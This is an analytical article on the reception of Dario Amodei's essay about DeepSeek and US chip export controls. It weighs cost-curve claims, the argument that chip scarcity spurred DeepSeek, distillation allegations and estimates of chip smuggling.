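# Reception and criticism of Dario Amodei's essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"

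## What the essay argued, and why DeepSeek was called a "Sputnik moment"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025. It concerns US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nine days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an AI model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a small fraction of their cost. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argued that the release made the controls more important.

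### The week of the comparison

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose base model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which is built on V3 and reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Both came with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters and run the models. By 27 January DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store. That day shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, fell 17%. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value, while shares in the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19% and those in the chip manufacturer TSMC more than 15%. Nvidia's loss was the biggest in one day for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Investors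 feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post a day earlier. Hetzner (2025) reported the post on the morning of the crash, in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, causing panic in the United States. President Eisenhower warned in 1958 that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and security, and the government set up NASA soon afterwards. The comparison therefore implies that a rival has leapt ahead and that the country must mobilise to catch up.

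President Trump more mildly called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American technology, as Turkel recounts in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*. The columnist Fareed Zakaria went further than Andreessen, writing in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the episode was in some ways "a much bigger deal than Sputnik". His reasoning was that few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's. DeepSeek, by contrast, was a private company that had shown its skill at low cost, in the technology Zakaria considers the most important for the future, despite years of American effort to stay ahead.

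Analysts at the foreign-policy institutes were mostly unconvinced by the Sputnik comparison. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, pointed out that the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek ran on American chips and drew on American research. Atalan added that the AI race proceeds by many small steps that rivals can copy from one another, so one launch does not decide it, and called DeepSeek's advance "not a Sputnik moment, yet". In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts of the Royal United Services Institute in London found few meaningful parallels, since Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and had more computing power to use them with. Roberts thought a real Sputnik moment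 would come if China put AI to work across its economy faster than the US did, or if Chinese scientists succeeded with a different kind of AI.

People could reject the slogan and still either support or oppose the controls. Atalan wanted the blanket restrictions replaced with narrower ones. In *DeepSeek*, Michael Froman (2025) collected opinions from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. One of them, Rush Doshi, divided the debate into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers suspect that DeepSeek had a covert supply of chips and expect the controls to have more effect later. The hypers hold that DeepSeek got around the controls, through ingenuity or by buying chips anyway, and that the policy is a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to loosen the controls and that the facts might eventually support stricter ones.

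### The chips and the rules

The dispute centers on three Nvidia chips from the Hopper generation. The H100 is the full version. The first round of controls, in October 2022, kept it out of China by limiting processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which linked chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had an interconnect speed of 300 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Its processing power was close to the H100's, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China.

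According to Georgetown University's CSET, a technology-policy centre, the second round in October 2023 was meant to close gaps that had become apparent over the first year. It stopped sales of the H800, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 for Chinese customers. A third round in December 2024 added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. In its last days, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes as the most comprehensive US attempt so far to regulate access to computing power worldwide.

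When R1 appeared, the H100 had never been legal to sell in China, the H800 had been legal for a time, and the H20 still was. Amodei wanted the H20 banned too. The US government imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025, but by July Nvidia was preparing to resume deliveries under an agreement with the Trump administration (Caixin Global, 2025).

Amodei publicly supported export controls before R1 was released. On 6 January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, published an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* titled *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They credited the controls with slowing China down, but warned that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set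 up data centres in countries that could still import the best chips. They wanted the US to track exported hardware and to supply such countries only on strict security terms. They rejected the objection that buyers would switch to Chinese chips, arguing that Huawei's were much worse and that China could hardly make enough for itself.

### Scaling laws, falling costs and a new kind of training

The essay of 29 January starts with three facts about how AI develops. The first is the scaling law, by which models improve smoothly as developers use more computing power to train them. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

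Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. An idea that doubles efficiency brings the cost of the 40% model down to $5 million. Amodei guessed that such gains, including better hardware, together cut the cost of a given quality of model about fourfold a year. Most of the essay's argument depends on this falling cost curve. He says companies spend the savings on training smarter models because those models are worth so much to them.

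That claim about spending contradicts the reasoning behind the Nvidia sell-off, and the research group Epoch AI reached a similar view from historical data. Spending on AI compute rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient. Epoch AI adds that this pattern holds only as long as better models keep opening up new uses, a condition Amodei leaves out. Cheaper goods don't necessarily attract more total spending, and investment in ordinary computing shrank as a share of the economy after 2000, once its markets were saturated.

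The third fact is that what companies scale sometimes changes. Until 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In 2024 developers added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model works through problems and training reinforces what leads to correct answers. Spending on this stage was still so small that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. So for a short while, any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. Amodei thought R1 was an example of this, and he found it much less interesting than V3 as engineering.

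Not everyone shared that low opinion of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes training V3 in several rounds: first on thousands of worked examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on selected outputs, and finally with more reinforcement learning to make the model helpful and harmless. DeepSeek had earlier built R1-Zero, which Amodei's essay does not mention. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. Sebastian Elbaum, another of the fellows Froman consulted, named learning without human intervention as one of DeepSeek's two outstanding advances.

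### Was V3 on the cost curve?

Amodei's main claim about DeepSeek is that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He praises its engineering, particularly a more efficient way of storing the text a model is processing and an unusually thorough use of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network handles each word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion at a time. He disputes the claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

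The $6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted 2.788 million H800 GPU hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek notes in the report that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. The number of hours is plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to V3's size and training data and got about 2.5 million.

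Amodei compares this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cost "a few $10M's" and finished training nine to twelve months before he wrote. If costs fall fourfold per year, an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which he estimates accounts for another factor of two. Multiplying four by two, it would be normal progress for V3 to cost one-eighth as much as Sonnet. Amodei concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

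Whether this follows depends on Sonnet's exact training cost, which Amodei did not disclose. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was on the trend at best, as he says, but if Sonnet cost more, V3 beat the trend. His phrase "a few $10M's" could mean a cost above or below $45 million. The Sonnet costs in the table are assumptions for illustration.

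| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | On-trend cost of V3 (one-eighth) | V3's reported cost of $5.6 million is |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3.75 million | about 49% above trend |
| $45 million | $5.6 million | on trend |
| $50 million | $6.25 million | about 11% below trend |

Readers could not check which row applies, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the essay relied on undisclosed evidence.

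The fourfold rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining algorithms alone improve about threefold a year. At that rate, over a full year, the break-even cost of Sonnet drops to about $33 million. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that Amodei may be crediting algorithms with gains that really come from more or better chips. This matters for measuring algorithmic progress, but less for comparing costs, where a saving counts whatever its source. The same post reports that matching the 2019 model GPT-2 became about 600 times cheaper in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate, estimating that the compute needed to match an existing model fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. V3 would be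 well behind that trend, though the estimate is very uncertain.

The choice of American model matters just as much. RUSI gives an estimated training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the other model Amodei names. One-eighth of that is nearly $10 million, well above what V3 cost. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite taking 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chips. That is eleven times V3's chip time, although they warn that differences in hardware and method complicate the comparison.

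The public figures therefore don't support a claim as strong as "at best". The broader point still holds. V3 was several times cheaper than its American counterparts, perhaps more than ten times, but far from the hundreds of times that the headlines implied. Epoch AI similarly wrote that V3's efficiency should not be seen as "highly unusual", and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* found that the advances were in line with long-standing trends and that only their Chinese origin was surprising.

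### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

Amodei then turned to policy, arguing that if efficiency gains went into smarter models, the leading companies would need more chips each year. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips, but considered it an open question whether China would.

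If China gets millions of chips, the result is what Amodei calls a bipolar world, in which both the US and China have very powerful AI. He doubts that this would stay balanced, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China does not get the chips, the result is a unipolar world, at least for a time, in which only the US and its allies have such systems. Because AI can help build better AI, this temporary lead might become lasting. Amodei considers well-enforced export controls the only thing that can keep millions of chips out of China, and so the most important factor in determining which world comes about. In a footnote, he says the aim is to prevent military dominance, and that China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits.

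Amodei argues that DeepSeek's success is not evidence against the controls, because the company was never very short of chips. He cites a report by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was a third to a half as many chips as a major American AI company had. CSIS lists them as at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Amodei takes the mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. But the count comes from anonymous sources, and he says it may not be true.

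Amodei says that DeepSeek did nothing unexpected, but also that its releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". The two claims can be reconciled if the news was that a Chinese company had, for the first time, been first to demonstrate the expected savings, which Amodei calls geopolitically significant. If Chinese engineers are as good as American ones, chips are the main advantage the US has left, and giving it up would do more harm than people had assumed. He therefore dismisses that week's panic but asks for much the same urgent national action against a serious rival as those who panicked.

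Readers disagreed on three questions. The first was whether the chip shortage had helped DeepSeek by forcing it to be inventive. Amodei denied this, while Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued that the controls might be speeding China up. The second was whether the controls could hold at the scale that mattered to Amodei, where smugglers would have to hide tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. That also depended on the US government's resolve, since a January 2026 rule, analysed by the think tank CNAS (2026), allowed exports of the H200, a stronger Hopper chip. The third was whether Amodei's motives and framing were sound. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised his position as a preference for living under all-powerful AI with American owners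 instead of Chinese ones.

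## Whether the chip shortage made DeepSeek better or held it back

The claim that the controls backfired rests on the idea that a company unable to improve a model by adding chips has to get more out of those it owns. John Villasenor wrote in the Brookings commentary that "scarcity fosters innovation", and he thought abundant computing power had left American companies with less reason to use it carefully. He also expected China to learn to make leading-edge chips eventually, at which point its companies would have both the hardware and the efficient methods they had developed without it. He made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, and for V3's final training run they look plausible.

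Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University made the same causal claim in an AFP story, published by the Bangkok Post as *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*. He said that limited access to chips had "forced the DeepSeek team to train more efficient models". He added that history shows it is impossible to "bottle up" a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy. That second point could be right without refuting Amodei, whose argument requires the controls only to delay China for a few years at a critical time.

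### What earlier controls did to the companies they hit

Some of the evidence in this debate concerns the wrong companies. In a passage about how Chinese firms adapted to the chip controls, Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor firms as a sign that controls strengthened the firms they affected. But all thirty firms in that study, Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* for CSIS, are from the US or allied countries. Schumacher used their earnings calls to sort them into firms affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, by the October 2022 controls, or by neither. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each measure.

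After the October 2022 export controls, spending rose 68% at the affected firms and 27% at the others. Schumacher's first explanation for the difference is that the affected firms were the ones selling to the booming AI market. Patent data were available only for the 2019 measure. Filings rose 21% at affected firms after that measure and 12% at the others. The study suggests that American suppliers could lose Chinese customers and keep innovating, but it provides no evidence on whether DeepSeek benefited.

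*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the critics much better evidence. In 2007 the US restricted exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18 after a review, so the economists could compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of the restricted goods from the US fell by 89.5%, and purchases from other countries did not make up the loss. The group's research spending rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison firms. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

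These effects are large, and they grew over time. But spending and patents measure a firm's effort better than its results. A manufacturer that has to reinvent a component it used to buy will spend more on research and may still have a worse product. Liu and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they found that patents unrelated to the restricted goods also rose, by 41.6%. Chen, in *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, reports on a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies, which similarly found that sanctions raised research investment in high-tech sectors, by 52.9%, but also made innovation significantly more expensive.

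The chip industry shows signs of the same response. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* credits the controls with a major shift by Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers. The shift is clearest in older, commodity chips, which developers don't use to train large AI models.

### The defenders' reply

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim answered the backfire argument a week after Amodei's essay, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They first pointed out that efficiency gains are normal. By their figures, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months for twelve years, and American companies with plenty of chips had contributed to that progress. This shows that V3 could have happened without a shortage, though the shortage may still have helped.

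Their second reply is stronger. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, most of which fail, and a company with fewer chips can run fewer of them. It is also less able to use what it finds, whereas American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods on far more hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives another reason to think a chip shortage holds back new ideas, which is that some improvements show their value only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and a laboratory that could run only small experiments might have overlooked it.

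Lin and Heim also argue that if scarcity drove innovation, startups with little compute would lead the field. That rebuts only the claim that scarcity is enough by itself. The critics can still say that a moderate shortage makes a company with plenty of money and talent more innovative, and that fairly describes DeepSeek.

The third reply was that controls need time. DeepSeek had acquired a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia A100 chips before the restrictions, and it trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia could once legally sell to China. According to RAND, the Commerce Department saw the H800 problem within a month of the first rules but took another year to fix it. V3 was therefore a poor test of the policy as it stood in 2025. But a defender of the controls can give this reply in any year, and it becomes less persuasive as Chinese models keep improving under the tighter rules.

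DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the problem was the ban on chips, not money. Lin and Heim and the AFP story both quote his phrase "the embargo on high-end chips". Liang was better placed to know than any outside analyst, and he had no obvious motive to help Washington by admitting that its policy hurt. His statement counts heavily against the idea that DeepSeek was better off with the controls. It is compatible with Ding's narrower claim, because a shortage can do harm and still push engineers towards something useful.

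Tarun Chhabra defended the controls in September 2025 by asking, "where would China be today if we didn't have the controls?" He was head of national security policy at Anthropic and had earlier coordinated technology and national security on President Biden's National Security Council. He told ChinaTalk, in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that China had the talent, energy and capital, so with chips as well it would be competing much more closely with the US. This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and both jobs gave Chhabra a professional stake in the answer. He also conceded that there was "next to no likelihood" of stopping China from developing its own chips, so his claim was about the years before it succeeds.

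### How much of V3 the chip rules explain

One way to test the causal claim is to look at the techniques DeepSeek's engineers used. The H800 was limited by its slower links to other chips in the same machine. If the export rules shaped V3, those techniques should include ones that reduce communication between chips.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes several ways to limit delays from moving data between chips. The engineers avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer's arithmetic across chips that depends on very fast links. They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which keeps the chips calculating on one batch of data while another is in transit, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic. They also limited each token, or fragment of a word, to experts on at most four machines. Avoiding tensor parallelism closely fits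 the H800's weakness, its slower links to other chips in the same machine. The other methods are less clearly responses to the H800's limits, because the network between machines is a bottleneck for H100s too, especially with a mixture-of-experts model that constantly sends data between machines.

V3's other savings have little to do with slow links. They include the compact storage and mixture-of-experts design that Amodei praised, and the use of 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. These methods reduce memory use or arithmetic on any chip, so any laboratory would want them. Having fewer chips, rather than slower ones, may have made DeepSeek interested in efficiency, but every company with a budget has some reason to be, and DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips.

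That reported stock is also a problem for Amodei's argument. He writes that DeepSeek could build V3 and R1 because it was not much more constrained than American companies, but also that the controls were working. If the first claim is true, the controls had done little to slow DeepSeek by January 2025. His evidence for the second, the mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, shows that the rules changed what DeepSeek bought, but not that they held the company back. The two claims are compatible only as a forecast that a company can gather tens of thousands of chips despite the rules, but not the millions that Amodei expects to matter.

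The critics' arguments are also in tension. Villasenor wrote that a black market and rented data centres abroad were weakening the controls. But the easier the controls were to evade, the less scarcity there was to push DeepSeek to innovate.

### DeepSeek after R1, and the gap with American models

DeepSeek kept releasing models under the tighter rules. It upgraded its V4 Pro in August 2026, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026), and launched V4.1-Flash in September. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and open weights, and its design makes it cheap to reread long documents or code. DeepSeek charged $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak times. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports benchmark scores above those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though early third-party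 evidence pointed to good value for money more than to a clear lead in intelligence. DeepSeek was still concentrating on efficiency nearly two years after V3, as the scarcity thesis would predict, but a company that competes on price would do so even without a shortage.

Several measurements suggest that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed. The first three rows of the table come from Stanford's AI Index, as Abiri reports them. The last comes from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, whose figures the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 published in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

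| Measure | Earlier US lead | Later US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |
| LiveBench, questions and puzzles of many kinds | 15% (early 2026), 9% (May 2026) | 3% (after V4.1-Flash, September 2026) |

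The rows use different tests, so they do not form one series. A lead of 1.7% in early 2025 and 15% a year later could mean that American companies moved further ahead again, or only that LiveBench is a harder test. A small gap near the top of a scale can also understate the difference between models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench against 83.4 for the best Anthropic model, so it lost about 14% more points than the Anthropic model did.

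V4.1-Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Lea cautioned that such rankings keep changing. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the state-owned China Daily called the 3% gap the lowest on record and stressed that more Chinese developers were now keeping pace with DeepSeek.

Public scores also leave out whatever companies keep to themselves. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic published results for three unreleased models in December 2026, and that the newest was well ahead of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

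Even with those reservations, the trend is awkward for Amodei. Abiri, citing Heim, says the United States has about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI as China, yet American models lead only modestly on public tests. The trend doesn't vindicate the critics either, because Chinese models may have improved for reasons unrelated to ingenuity under pressure, and test scores don't identify the cause.

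### Distillation as a rival explanation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, said that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek and five other companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies accused DeepSeek of running an organised campaign since at least late 2024, partly to save on compute and research. They also called the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation.

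The advisory is less convincing about R1 and V3, the models that started the argument. The NSA, CISA and FBI list American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train them. The list includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out months after R1, and the last two came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, which might explain some of the entries, and it could have used older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, in time for the original releases. But the agencies' dates are inconsistent, and their case is stronger for Chinese models in general than for the original V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025. In his essay, Amodei took no position on distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1.

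Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. The same researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it repeatedly.

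A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. None of these three sources is neutral. Reuters noted that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do and doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power.

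V3 offers some support for the two dissenters. A developer who collects a rival's answers learns what a good answer looks like, which can make training more productive, but does not learn from them how to schedule traffic between thousands of H800s. DeepSeek's engineers had to work that out themselves, and other companies could read how they did it. American companies borrow too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. That practice differs from distilling a closed model against its owner's terms, but it suggests that the Chinese models are more than poor copies.

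If the US official is right, the critics' account of homegrown invention is much weaker. The defenders also have to accept that chip controls still let Chinese companies benefit from American compute without owning it, though they can reply that a company that learns from another's outputs will tend to stay behind it.

### Better algorithms or more chips

Anthropic later supplied evidence that complicates its chief executive's argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he was discussing how to pace AI development, not chip policy. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations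 to train.

By a rough calculation, DeepSeek's reported chip stock of early 2025 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under five months. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations at the standard estimate of six per parameter per token. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about thirty times as large and would take about 85 million H800 hours at the speed V3 trained. The stock was equivalent to roughly 24,500 H800s, if an H20's performance is 6.7 times lower, by RAND's figure.

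If the unconfirmed count is right, a company with that stock could have trained a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, but it would have had no chips left for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers. This is why Kaplan could also call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research without contradicting himself. Companies use compute to find better algorithms, which was Lin and Heim's second point. But good algorithms, unlike chips, spread through papers, staff and open models, so a lead based on algorithms is harder to protect with export controls.

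Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest how long a lead in compute might last. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's much faster estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold, tracks the model that reached each level with the least compute, so it is closer to what a company trying to catch up would experience. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's compute and never gets more, but gets the same methods. It would match the rival's current model in about fifteen months at Epoch AI's rate, ten months at the lower MIRI rate and seven at the higher one.

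By then the rival would have advanced further. On these assumptions, a tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of six to 15 months. That lead matters a great deal to Amodei, who expects AI to speed up its own development within such a period, but much less to Ding, who argued that the technology will eventually spread.

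## Whether the controls can keep millions of chips out of China

How long an American lead lasts depends partly on how many chips Chinese companies can get. Amodei did not believe the US had ever designed the controls to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but he thought they had to stop it from getting millions.

Amodei bases his argument on cost. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips were worth about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, so a million would cost about $20 billion. He thought buyers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. He told ChinaTalk that a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, "approaching 100 billion", which is up to five times the $20 billion implied by his own price.

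DeepSeek never confirmed SemiAnalysis's count of 50,000 chips, and Amodei had to correct himself after telling some interviewers that they were all H100s. A hostile commentary, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, accused him of using a rumour about smuggled chips to dispute V3's $6 million cost, and then forgetting the smuggling when he denied that the controls had failed. But the essay accepts the $6 million figure and treats only some of the chips as smuggled. Its argument would be the same if DeepSeek had 20,000 chips or 100,000, because it depends on smuggling becoming much harder somewhere below a million.

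CSIS attributed DeepSeek's success partly to failures in how the US had first implemented the controls. It thought the controls could still work if the US prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a viable Chinese alternative. Neither condition covers Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which they can also do.

### Smuggling

Prosecutors and reporters have since described smuggling on a scale well beyond DeepSeek's reported stock. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* recounts a 2025 Financial Times finding that traders sold $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in China in the three months after the US tightened its rules. The chips included the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. At that rate, selling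 a million chips would take about ten years.

The largest prosecution concerns the server maker Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder, Wally Liaw, and others over the diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI estimates held about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of the servers to China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors say the 2,107 servers that Super Micro's compliance staff counted in August 2025 were non-working dummies. The indictment also cites a December 2025 recording in which the broker Willy Sun and several others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap the machines' serial-number labels just before government inspectors came. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

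In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They allege that 74 of the servers reached China, which would be about 600 chips at the usual eight per server. In October, US agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. The shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Сизов's *Американця звинувачують у незаконному постачанні чіпів Nvidia до Китаю* (2026), so prosecutors took about two years to bring a case involving perhaps 15,000 chips.

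The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to judge. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

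Epoch AI's list of alleged cases up to the end of 2025, which includes Super Micro and all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips, comes to about 157,000 chips. Adding the Financial Times's $1 billion, the Lui case and the Taiwanese servers brings the total to a little under 200,000. That is well below a million, even if every allegation is true and none of the cases overlap. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on accounts from two people who know the executive. Adding those chips would more than double the total, but it is unclear how many overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

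Known smuggling cases are only part of the trade, so several researchers have tried to estimate the rest. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 chips by the end of 2025. Many were Blackwells, so their combined processing power equalled that of about 660,000 H100s (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million).

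Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It took the chips that smugglers allegedly diverted from legitimate buyers and scaled that number up to account for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. The central results, 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, are fairly close. But the detection rate in the first method, about 25%, is a guess based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method borrows from CNAS's model, which Grunewald co-wrote, so the published estimates are less independent than their agreement suggests.

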